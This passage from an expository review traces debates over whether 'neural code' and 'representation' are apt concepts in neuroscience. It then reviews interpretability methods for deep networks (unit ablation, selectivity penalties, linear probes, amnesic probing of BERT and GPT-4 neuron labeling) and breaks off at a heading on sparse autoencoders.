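Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, agreed that nobody sits in the brain decoding messages, but thought Brette was "preaching to the converted." He argued that cognitive science should explain what organisms can do, and that the way to prove an explanation is to build a machine that can do the same things. Cardiologists can show that they understand the heart by building an artificial one that pumps blood. For Harnad, the equivalent for the mind is a robot that can do everything a person can do, so well that people can't tell it from a person.

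The robot's symbols would be grounded in its ability to pick out and handle the things they refer to. A program that only converses would not be enough, because its symbols get their meaning from the people who read them.

By this standard, Harnad considered it harmless to call activity in the sensory pathways a neural code. To show otherwise, Brette would have to name an ability, even one as simple as detecting the delay between the ears, that scientists can't explain causally while they use the word. Brette could hardly do so, since a correct explanation stays correct whatever people call its parts. But Harnad's test doesn't address Brette's complaint that the word makes scientists accept explanations too early. Harnad also applied the question of who reads the code to Brette's own talk of neural representations, asking, "representation of what, to whom?"

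### Behaving as if

Brette took the distinction between "as if" and "realist" claims, which he used against Gallistel, from Rahnev's commentary, *The Bayesian brain*. Many researchers describe the brain as Bayesian because people often combine uncertain evidence with earlier expectations about as well as Bayes' rule allows. Rahnev objects that this behavior does not support the realist view that the brain itself contains the probabilities and performs the calculation.

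Suppose most sounds come from near straight ahead. Their true directions vary around that point with variance P, and an animal's measurement m of a direction contains noise with variance N. If both follow the usual bell curve, the best estimate of the direction is

m × P / (P + N)

With P = 300 and N = 100, in squared degrees, the animal should turn three quarters of the measured angle, or 15 degrees for a measurement of 20. An animal that had learned by trial and error to turn three quarters of the measured angle would behave identically without having P or N anywhere in its brain. If background noise suddenly raised N to 300, the best response would be to turn only half the measured angle. If the animal made this change at once, that would be evidence that something in its brain tracks the noise, but a circuit whose responses simply weaken in noise could produce the same change.

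Rahnev adds that researchers find suboptimal behavior at least as often as optimal behavior. A truly Bayesian brain would also need an ideal observer's knowledge. Real brains have to learn which stimuli are possible and how those stimuli affect neurons, so they would need probabilities for both, which the usual models leave out. In 2019 Rahnev knew of no direct evidence for the realist view.

### Attacked from both sides

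Huetz and colleagues, Gauthier and colleagues, and Birch thought Brette opposed representation, while Keijzer, Aranyosi and Harnad thought Brette was too attached to it. Brette attributed these conflicting readings to an assumption both groups shared, that a representation is an encoding. On that assumption, anyone who rejects encodings must either reject representations or be inconsistent.

Brette rejects the assumption that a percept is simply a state of the brain, and suggests speaking of representational processes instead. In the television series *Bewitched*, a housewife twitches her nose and everyone else freezes, then twitches it again and they carry on without noticing. If a percept were simply a brain state, these people would keep having the same experience while frozen. Brette thinks they would not, because perceiving is something that people do.

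The story counts against the idea that a momentary pattern of activity is enough for a percept, but not against the view that activity represents something only through its effects on a receiver, because freezing stops those effects too. Brette's position also leaves a practical gap, since researchers still need to know what makes a process representational if being tuned to something does not.

### Correlation, causal role and purpose

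*Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022) filled this gap with three requirements. Neural activity that represents something must correlate with it, have a causal role in behavior, and serve a purpose through that behavior. An earlier version, *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (2021), drew four criteria from philosophy, also starting with correlation. Kording had also co-written the commentary on mediation.

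In the two-neuron example, neuron B meets only the first requirement. Neuron A meets the first two, and it meets the third if turning toward the stimulus helps the animal, such as by bringing it to food.

Requiring a purpose excludes cases that meet the other two requirements. In some people with epilepsy, a flickering light triggers a seizure. Activity in the cortex then correlates with the flicker and makes the limbs jerk, but few people would say it represents the flicker, since the jerking serves no purpose. Purpose also makes error possible. If A fires 20 spikes for a leftward stimulus and the animal turns away from its food, one can say that A misrepresented the direction, not just that the correlation is imperfect.

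Purpose is the hardest of the three to test. Experimenters can choose at random when to stimulate a neuron, but they cannot rerun an animal's evolution. But they can study purposes an animal has learned, for instance by changing which action brings a reward and checking whether the neurons' role changes too.

### How researchers use the word

Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, surveyed scientists to extract criteria from their use of the term "representation". Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, asked researchers how to describe the results of invented experiments, rather than asking them to define the term.

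An international group of 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers completed the survey. Favela and Machery recruited through blogs, mailing lists, social media and 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, so no one can tell how typical the respondents were. Each respondent read about a brain response to pictures of faces and other things, then rated six descriptions of it from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three descriptions implied that the response stands for something (it "represents" the stimulus, is "about" it or "identifies" it), two were causal ("responds to" and "processes"), and one was that the response "carries information."

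| Study | What respondents read |
|---|---|
| 1 | The response came either from a single neuron or from a whole brain area |
| 2 | The area responded either only to faces or to faces and houses |
| 3 | The response correlated perfectly with faces; half the respondents also learned that the area belonged to a wider network |
| 4 | An area that responds to faces responded once to a house |

Favela and Machery found little difference between disciplines, although they had predicted that philosophers would draw more distinctions than scientists. All groups preferred the causal descriptions and were uncertain about which brain activity counts as a representation. In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) wrote that ratings of the causal descriptions clustered at the ends of the scale, whereas those of "represents" clustered around the middle. Favela and Machery suggested that scientists might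 need to reform the concept of representation or drop it.

Richmond objects that concepts do more than sort things into groups. Engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids, and a survey asking them whether traffic is a fluid would miss the point of the model. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa warn against premature definitions, since scientists often don't know what they are looking for until they find it. Favela and Machery later softened their own view, arguing that some variation in how people use the term may be acceptable and may even help disciplines communicate, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 213 Representations in Minds and Brains*.

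The comparison with traffic works only as long as nobody draws literal conclusions from it. Neuroscientists do draw conclusions from the word "represents," in particular that the brain uses the activity, so it matters whether the word applies. However, the survey is weaker evidence of confusion than it may seem. A respondent who accepted all three of Baker and colleagues' requirements, and who read only that an area responds to faces, should have been unsure, because the description did not include the evidence needed to decide.

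### Four dimensions of evidence

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed scheme with four dimensions. They say it makes explicit what neuroscientists have been doing all along. Their running example is an experiment in which a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Here s is the feature of interest (ripeness), n is any other feature (such as color), r is the neural response and b is the decision.

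Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes:

I(s;r) / H(s)

It equals 1 if one can infer ripeness from the response without error. Decoding models estimate it.

Specificity divides the same mutual information by the entropy of the response:

I(s;r) / H(r)

It equals 1 if nothing except ripeness makes the response vary. Encoding models, which predict the response from the stimulus, estimate it.

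Invariance measures whether other features affect the response once the feature of interest is fixed:

1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

The second term is the share of the remaining variation that the other features explain. If the response to equally ripe apples depends on their color, invariance is below 1.

Functionality means that later processes in the brain use what the response conveys about the feature. It has no formula of this kind because, as Pohl and colleagues put it, citing Brette among others, "use implies causality." The best evidence comes from changing the response while keeping the stimulus and the task the same. In a 1990 experiment they cite, Salzman and colleagues stimulated motion-sensitive neurons in area MT of monkeys, and the monkeys' reports of motion shifted toward the direction to which those neurons respond most strongly.

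Pohl and colleagues do not expect real neurons to score perfectly, because noise and arousal lower specificity and a representation can be inaccurate. If a person who is bad at telling trees apart takes many of them for beeches, the response has low sensitivity to species but may still represent species.

### A neuron tuned to interaural delay

The numbers below describe an invented neuron in the auditory brainstem. The sound reaches either the left or right ear first, by 200 microseconds, and has either a low or high pitch. All four combinations are equally likely, and the neuron's spike count for a given combination never varies.

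| Sound | Left ear first | Right ear first |
|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | 10 spikes | 20 spikes |
| High pitch | 20 spikes | 30 spikes |

A count of 10 spikes means that the sound reached the left ear first, and 30 means that it reached the right ear first. A count of 20, which occurs on half the trials, is equally consistent with either. The spike count therefore removes 0.5 bit of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the delay, so sensitivity is 0.5. The entropy of the spike count is 1.5 bits, so specificity is about 0.33. Once the delay is fixed, pitch accounts for all the remaining variation in the count, so invariance is 0.

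An experimenter who played only low-pitched sounds would miss the problem, as with the cone tested at a single intensity, because sensitivity and specificity would both be 1. Pohl and colleagues deal with this by calculating sensitivity conditional on n, which here means given the pitch. That sensitivity is 1, so the neuron could indicate the delay to a receiver with separate information about pitch. The calculation doesn't show that such a receiver exists.

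To test functionality, an experimenter could play a low-pitched sound that reaches the left ear first and drive the neuron from 10 spikes to 20. If the animal then looks further to the right, the brain uses the response to locate sounds. If it behaves as though the pitch were higher, the brain uses the response for pitch. The spike count is the same in both cases, so only the animal's behavior can distinguish them. In practice, changing one neuron among hundreds would probably have too small an effect to measure, so the experimenter would have to drive many similar neurons and could conclude less about any one of them.

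The formula for invariance can give a noisier neuron a higher score. Suppose the neuron adds one extra spike on a random half of the trials, whatever the sound. Its dependence on pitch does not change, but the variation that remains once the delay is fixed doubles from 1 bit to 2. Pitch now explains only half of that variation, so invariance rises from 0 to 0.5. Researchers should therefore not use this number to compare neurons that differ in noise.

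### Orientation, number and place

Pohl and colleagues apply the scheme to three long-running research programs, on orientation in V1, number in the parietal cortex, and location in the hippocampus. In the research on number, inactivating number-sensitive neurons in monkeys stopped the animals from responding to number, which is evidence of functionality. But in a human brain-scanning study, the number that parts of the parietal cortex preferred depended on the size of the items, so critics suspect that these neurons represent a mixture of number and size. The two views could be reconciled if the neurons represent number in particular only when the task requires it. The scheme is useful here because it makes clear that the disagreement is about invariance, which more evidence of functionality would not settle.

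Pohl and colleagues cite weaker evidence of functionality for V1. Researchers can predict a monkey's report of orientation from V1 activity even when the stimulus stays the same, which Pohl and colleagues take to suggest that random variation in V1 causes the report. But they also cite a 2020 study by Wilming and colleagues, in which activity reflecting a person's choice fed back into early visual areas. The V1 activity that predicts a monkey's report could therefore reflect a decision forming elsewhere.

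For the hippocampus, they count de Lavilléon and colleagues' experiment on sleeping mice as an intervention showing that place cells are functional, although it did not change the place cell's spikes. Robinson and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence. When they stimulated place cells, the animals behaved in ways appropriate to those cells' preferred locations, although the animals were elsewhere.

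### Which complaints remain

These criteria cover much of Brette's first argument. A cone whose response depends on brightness as well as wavelength fails the invariance criterion, and a decodable signal that affects nothing fails the functionality criterion. Pohl and colleagues also distinguish a decoder that only measures information from a model of how the brain reads the response. Unlike an ideal observer, such a model has to predict individual reports, including mistakes. If a bar is tilted 30 degrees and a person says 25, the model must specify whether the error arises in the neural response or at a later stage.

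Gomez-Marin's objection still applies, because the experimenter still chooses s and n. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge the risk. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red and every unripe one is green, a response to color will look like a response to ripeness. The calculation also cannot reveal a feature that nobody thought to include. Such omissions are likely when an animal's concerns differ from ours.

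Part of Cisek's objection also still applies. If a neuron steers the animal according to both food and hunger, it scores poorly on invariance to hunger, although its dependence on hunger may be what makes it useful. Pohl and colleagues allow that a response may depend on the task and still represent something, but they do not extend this to the animal's needs in general. Their scheme also leaves out purpose. When a person takes an oak for a beech, the sensitivity score falls, but one can't tell from the score why this counts as a mistake. Baker and colleagues' third requirement provides a reason, so the two proposals work better together. Pohl and colleagues say their scheme is not meant to settle what a representation is.

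All these criteria describe a path from stimulus to response to behavior, whereas Brette wanted models in which behavior also changes the stimulus. He later pursued that aim by studying *Paramecium*, an organism so small that one model can cover both its electrical activity and its swimming. It is unclear how far this approach extends to animals that act on things they can no longer sense, as the cat does after the click. In 2019 Brette criticized theories based on feedback control for failing to explain such behavior.

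## Selective units and probes in deep networks (2017–2022)

Santoro and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind asked what Brette's critique means for people who build artificial intelligence. They argued that some of the most notable progress in AI had come from studying learning, optimization and control, with little attention to codes. Their example was AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program. Its designers specified its goal, how it interacts with the game, how it plans its moves and how it learns, all without relying on ideas about neural coding. Researchers do sometimes find familiar codes in trained networks, but as a by-product of training. For instance, networks trained to navigate have developed units that resemble grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around.

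Santoro and colleagues also make a version of the argument about loops. An agent's decisions determine what it observes next, so a theory of how inputs produce internal responses leaves out much of what the agent's designer needs to know.

This is sensible advice for engineers, but explaining a network is a different job from building one. Its designers may know exactly how it learned without knowing which properties of the input it relies on. Networks are at least easier to study than brains because, as Santoro and colleagues note, researchers have full access to a network's training data and can inspect and change any of its activations.

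### Which of Brette's premises carry over

Two premises of the critique apply to networks almost unchanged. Researchers still choose the test inputs and the properties to look for, so a unit that seems to respond to dogs might respond to fur if they tried more pictures. A probe, the small classifier that predicts a property from activations, is still a decoder outside the network. Its codebook comes from the researcher, who supplies the correct label for every training example.

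The argument from time windows loses much of its force. In a feedforward network, where activations pass through the layers in one direction, each layer computes

a(next) = f(Wa + b)

where a is the list of activations in the layer before, W and b are numbers set by training, and f is a simple function applied to each unit. The numbers a researcher records are the same numbers that enter this calculation, so nobody has to average spikes over time to get them. Averages can still cause trouble when researchers calculate them afterward. A unit's mean activation over a thousand pictures of cats, for example, does not occur while the network processes any one of them.

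The loop argument is weaker too, because no layer affects an earlier one during a single pass. It regains some force when a network's output affects its next input, as when a robot moves or a language model adds a word to the text it is continuing. Even then, the process runs in separate steps, which researchers can record one by one. Barack and Jaegle had pointed out that algorithms are dynamical systems that run in discrete steps.

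However, knowing that activations are causes doesn't tell researchers which properties a network uses. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes that they can describe completely how later layers act on the activations and still learn very little about how the network handles a property such as a word's part of speech. Suppose an input has two properties, s and z, and two units respond to both:

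x₁ = s + z

x₂ = s − z

If two units have the values x₁ = s + z and x₂ = s − z, and the next layer adds them, it gets 2s. A researcher can recover z perfectly by subtracting one unit from the other, but z has no effect on the output. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output from 2s to s − z. This shows that x₁ has a causal role, but not that the intact network uses z, because the output depends on z only as a result of the ablation.

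### Do selective units matter more?

In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues reported that a single unit in a network trained to predict text tracked the text's sentiment. Others had found units that responded to particular objects in pictures. These units are the artificial counterpart of neurons with clean tuning curves, and they naturally seemed especially important to the network.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption. (Two of them, David Barrett and Matthew Botvinick, later co-wrote the DeepMind commentary on Brette.) They borrowed a measure of class selectivity from neuroscience:

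selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class of picture it responds to most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for ships and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that responds only to ships has a selectivity of 1. Morcos and colleagues then held one unit at a time at zero and measured how much worse the network did on pictures it had not seen in training. In networks that apply the same filter at every position in a picture, they treated all copies of a filter as one unit.

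| Network | Pictures | Relation between selectivity and damage |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Almost none (rank correlation 0.095) |
| 11 layers | CIFAR-10 (small pictures in 10 classes) | Ablating selective units did less damage (rank correlation −0.428) |
| 50 layers | ImageNet (pictures in 1,000 classes) | Ablating selective units did no more damage |

The negative correlation for CIFAR-10 came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. Morcos and colleagues found similar results when they replaced selectivity with mutual information. This is direct evidence that the amount of class information in a unit's activation is a poor guide to how much the network depends on that unit. They suggested that methods that try to understand networks through their most selective units "may be misleading," but cautioned that they had not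 tested units selective for features other than classes.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations and measured the effect on each class separately. They used two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points for bedrooms and by 23 for youth hostels.

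The two studies are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues say, because an average over hundreds of classes hides severe damage to a few. They tested the Places networks on 200 pictures per class, or 73,000 in all, so a drop of 0.2 points in overall accuracy is about 146 pictures. Bedrooms and youth hostels alone account for 76 of them. For more than half the units in the same layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to hurt the class it affected most, even though selectivity didn't predict the loss in overall accuracy.

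The worst-affected of 365 classes will always show some damage by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by also removing random directions in activation space, each a mixture of many units. This did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing single units did, so the specialization of single units was real. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes some units that matter for most classes, some that matter for specific classes and some that don't matter at all.

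The ablations alone would not have revealed what the bed unit responds to. A researcher who knew only which class lost the most accuracy might have called it a youth hostel unit, much as the microprocessor study could have called some transistors "Donkey Kong transistors". Zhou and colleagues avoided this mistake because they also looked at the pictures that activated the unit most. They needed both methods because tuning and ablation answered different questions.

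### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens to a network that loses a unit it developed in training. It cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. It can also miss a property that several units share, since the others may make up for the loss of one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. Training adjusts a network to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, and they added a term to it:

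loss = classification loss − α × (mean selectivity of the units)

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

With α at 0, ResNet18 reached 51.57 percent accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and its mean selectivity was 0.35. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 percent. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy dropped back to its level at α = 0. Positive values of α, which rewarded selectivity, reduced accuracy at every setting tested, down to about 25 percent at α = 5. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by 2 percentage points.

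The network might have moved its selectivity from single units to combinations of units, as with x₁, x₂ and z in the example above. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the combinations with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not simply moved. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the best combinations stayed about as selective as before. This makes sense because these layers are close to the output, where the network assigns a class.

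*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from this experiment that examining class selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring" for understanding how networks function. That goes further than the evidence. The experiment shows that a network can classify pictures well with much less selective units, so the task doesn't require selectivity. But a network trained with the penalty is a different network, and an ordinary AlexNet still loses 23 points on youth hostels without its bed unit. The experiment does give researchers good reason to look beyond single units, which they later did with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

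### Training a probe

Probes look for a property across a whole layer at once. To find out whether a language model's activations carry the tense of a sentence, a researcher runs many sentences through the model and saves the activations h from one layer, along with the correct tense of each sentence. The model itself does not change. A linear probe gives each possible label k a score,

score_k = w_k · h + b_k

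which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct labels become as probable as possible, and the researcher then tests the probe on new sentences.

Harding explains what success proves. Let Z be the property and L the probe's average loss on new examples, in bits, where the loss for one example is log₂ of one over the probability the probe gave to the correct label. Then

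I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L

If past and present tense are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.4 bit proves that the activations carry at least 0.6 bit of information about tense. The inequality gives only a lower bound, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing.

A probe's high accuracy can also be misleading. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that probes can do well even on labels assigned to words at random, by memorizing which label goes with which word. And if 86 percent of the examples have the same label, a probe that is right 90 percent of the time is only 4 percentage points better than always guessing that label.

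### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network would carry a property that was no help in its task. The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They selected about 70,000 training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense cannot help a network tell these pairs apart, since it never varies. They trained a second network on equally many pairs of mixed tense, then trained probes to detect tense in both. (The probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so they were not linear.)

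The probes did almost equally well on the two networks. These results are for one design, which reads each sentence in both directions and averages the activations. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Training pairs | Probe accuracy, word vectors learned beforehand | Probe accuracy, word vectors learned from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed tenses | 82.9% | 63.8% |
| Past tense only | 82.8% | 63.1% |

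Much of the information came from word vectors, as the second column of results shows. Networks of this kind usually start with these vectors, which are lists of numbers for each word that another program has learned from a large body of text, and which already contain a good deal of information about tense. Without them the probes did much worse, but still better than chance, and again it made little difference whether the task could have required tense.

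The procedure for sorting sentences by tense agreed with an established set of labels only 89 percent of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it far more often than chance. Networks with fewer units carried less of this useless information, perhaps because they had less room for it.

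These experiments show that a network can carry information about a property its task does not require, but they don't fully establish that the network does not use it. The network trained only on past-tense pairs might give different answers if its tense-related activations were changed, because nothing in its training would have discouraged that. A researcher would have to change those activations to find out.

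### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, intervened on BERT, a widely used language model trained to fill in missing words. Their method starts with a linear probe. If the probe's weights are w, one can remove the direction it relies on from the activations h:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

The probe's weighted sum w · h′ is now always zero, so the probe is useless, but a new probe may still detect the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained one probe after another, removing each one's direction, until a new probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. They then had the model predict words from what was left of the representation.

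In the two-unit example, a linear probe for z uses the difference x₁ − x₂. Removing that direction leaves both units at s, so their sum is still 2s. Unlike ablating one unit, this test correctly shows that the network does not use z.

Removing anything from the activations might harm the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly before any removal.

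| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing the most common label) | Directions removed | Words correct without the property | Words correct without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, basic | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
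| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between how accurately a probe detects a property and how much removing that property harms the model's predictions. A probe can tell whether a word begins a phrase far better than guessing can, but removing that information didn't hurt the predictions at all. For the type of name, such as a person or a place, the probe improved on guessing by only about 7 points, but removing the property made the model's predictions about 11 points worse. With only six properties, the correlation means little by itself, but the phrase result is enough to show that a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses the information.

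However, these figures come from an odd test in which the model could see the word it had to predict and only needed to reproduce it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at about 57 percent. Removing the basic part of speech reduced it to 33 percent, compared with 55 percent when they removed random directions. Removing phrase ends now lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, about a point more than removing random directions did. The model may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to work out a missing word. When they removed the properties at earlier layers, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle of the network, so the model may already have used this information by the last layer.

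### What else removal can damage

An operation meant to remove one property can also remove others. Suppose a layer has two units, x and y, and the next layer gets a verb's tense from x and its number (singular or plural) from x + y. Removing tense sets x to zero, which also leaves the wrong value for number. If the model then writes "are" where it should write "is," the mistake doesn't show whether it needed tense. This can happen even if the two properties are uncorrelated in the language, as long as they share a direction in the activations. Harding makes this objection to the method of Elazar and colleagues, and adds that removing a property completely is more drastic than a test of use requires.

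The risk grows with the number of directions removed. BERT's layers have 768 dimensions. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 directions when the target word was visible and 820 when it was hidden. The second count is more than a layer has dimensions, so the removal left nothing to predict from. Accuracy fell to 4.7 percent, but removing 820 random directions had the same effect, so the drop is not evidence about grammar.

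To check whether the removal had also taken out other information, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct label for each word and retrained its last step. When the words were visible, accuracy recovered completely for the basic part of speech but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, which suggests that removing the relations had removed other information too. Even a full recovery is weak evidence that nothing else was lost, because retraining can also teach the model to make up for other losses.

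The kinds of mistakes BERT made are more informative than their number. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about basic part of speech, BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden determiners (words such as "the" and "a") fell from 82 to 17 percent, while its accuracy for nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. In some sentences, it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say." One would expect this pattern if BERT had lost information about which part of speech was needed, and general damage would be unlikely to produce it.

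Removal can also leave too much information behind, because the method finds only what a linear probe can extract, and a later layer may be able to use the rest. When Elazar and colleagues removed the part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers did only 6 to 13 points worse than usual. So a removal that changes nothing doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the property.

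### Harding's criteria and later views

Harding proposed three criteria for saying that activations in a language model represent a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

A successful probe shows that a model's representations contain information about a property. To show that the model uses this information, a researcher has to reduce it while leaving information about other properties alone, and the model has to get worse "in an expected way." For example, a model may prefer "is" to "are" when continuing "the man with the children." If it uses information about number, removing that information should make the two words about equally likely. If the model instead switched to "was," it would be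 doing worse, but that would not be evidence that it used number, because "was" is also singular.

For the third criterion, Harding imagines a different experiment. BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could change the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, again changing nothing else. If the suspicion is right, BERT should become more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. This is a better test than removal, because an accidental change is more likely to make a model worse than to correct a specific mistake.

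Harding acknowledges that this is an ideal. No one can train a probe for every other property an intervention might disturb, so researchers have to choose which ones to check. Harding also takes the model's task as given, which avoids the question of what the model's activations are ultimately for. In animals, that question was the hardest part of deciding whether neural activity represents something.

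*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to Harding's first two but drops the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a model's successes and failures. It also objects that tying the criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general. Researchers can accept both points and still run the waltz experiment, since it tests whether the model uses the property.

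Recent work supports the main conclusion about probes. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that a system can share a great deal of mutual information with something in its environment without having any state that represents that thing, meaning a state that affects later processing because of what it is about. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation" and distinguished four questions about an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it. The output of the retina, for example, contains useful information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process that output much further before a linear decoder could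 extract the information.

By this scheme, a linear probe tests for information in a usable format. Calling the format usable assumes something about what the later layers can do, but the assumption is reasonable for networks whose layers begin by taking weighted sums. Only an intervention can show whether the network uses the information. The review does not reserve the word "representation" for states that pass all four tests, because researchers with different aims need different concepts. In machine learning, people often call any layer's activations a representation of the input, and by that standard BERT's last layer represents phrase boundaries whether or not anything depends on them.

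## Labels for neurons and features in language models (2023–2026)

A researcher must choose a property, such as tense, before training a probe. Automatic labeling instead starts with a unit and uses a language model to describe what the unit responds to. This lets researchers label hundreds of thousands of units without deciding in advance what to look for. The usual procedure tests only what makes a unit active, although a label such as "mentions of Paris" sounds like an account of what the unit does in the network.

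### How a neuron gets its label

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older and much smaller model, GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The researchers ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and recorded each neuron's activation at every token (a word or part of a word). They gave GPT-4 the 20 texts that activated a neuron most and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a test text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

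Suppose a neuron's activations for the six words "We flew to Paris in May" are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0. If GPT-4 is given the label "mentions of Paris" and predicts 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 1. If someone then sets all the neuron's outgoing connections to zero, it can no longer affect anything. Its activations on these texts do not change, so its label and score stay the same, which shows that the score measures only how well the label corresponds to the activations.

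Bills and colleagues also devised a score that involves an intervention. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2's output changed, then compared this with the change from using the neuron's average activation instead:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

This took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. But the ablation score does not show how much a neuron matters either, because it is a ratio. A neuron with changes of 0.0001 and 0.001 scores 0.9, the same as a neuron with changes of 0.01 and 0.1, which has a hundred times the effect.

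OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the same research, reports labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI says a neuron that activates on periods might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the method cannot tell which. It adds that even high-scoring labels might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, "since they are simply describing a correlation."

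### Swapping the values of labeled neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words that fit each label and collected sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons activated for only 64 percent of the words that fit their labels, and only half of what activated them fit the labels. One neuron labeled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence.

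They explain how a label can score so well and still be this inaccurate. The original score used ten texts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001." The mistake will show up only if one of the random texts contains "2001." If one text in a thousand does, the chance is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

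or about one in two hundred.

Better labels would fix this problem, but they would not show what the neurons do, so Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons. GPT-2 can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year in a form that the model uses, setting it to its value for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests on neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. These categories cover 27 percent of all the labels.

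Neurons chosen by their labels changed the answers about as often as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where the labeled neurons did better. Choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words in the test sentences worked far better than either method. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 percent of the effect.

In the study, correlation measured on the task itself was a good guide to which groups of neurons mattered to the model's behavior, while GPT-4's labels were not. The study is therefore a poor argument against using correlation to find candidates. However, correlation picked out groups of hundreds of neurons rather than single ones, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron was enough to change the model's behavior. That doesn't prove that any one of them had no role, since others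 may carry the same information.

### Sparse autoencoders

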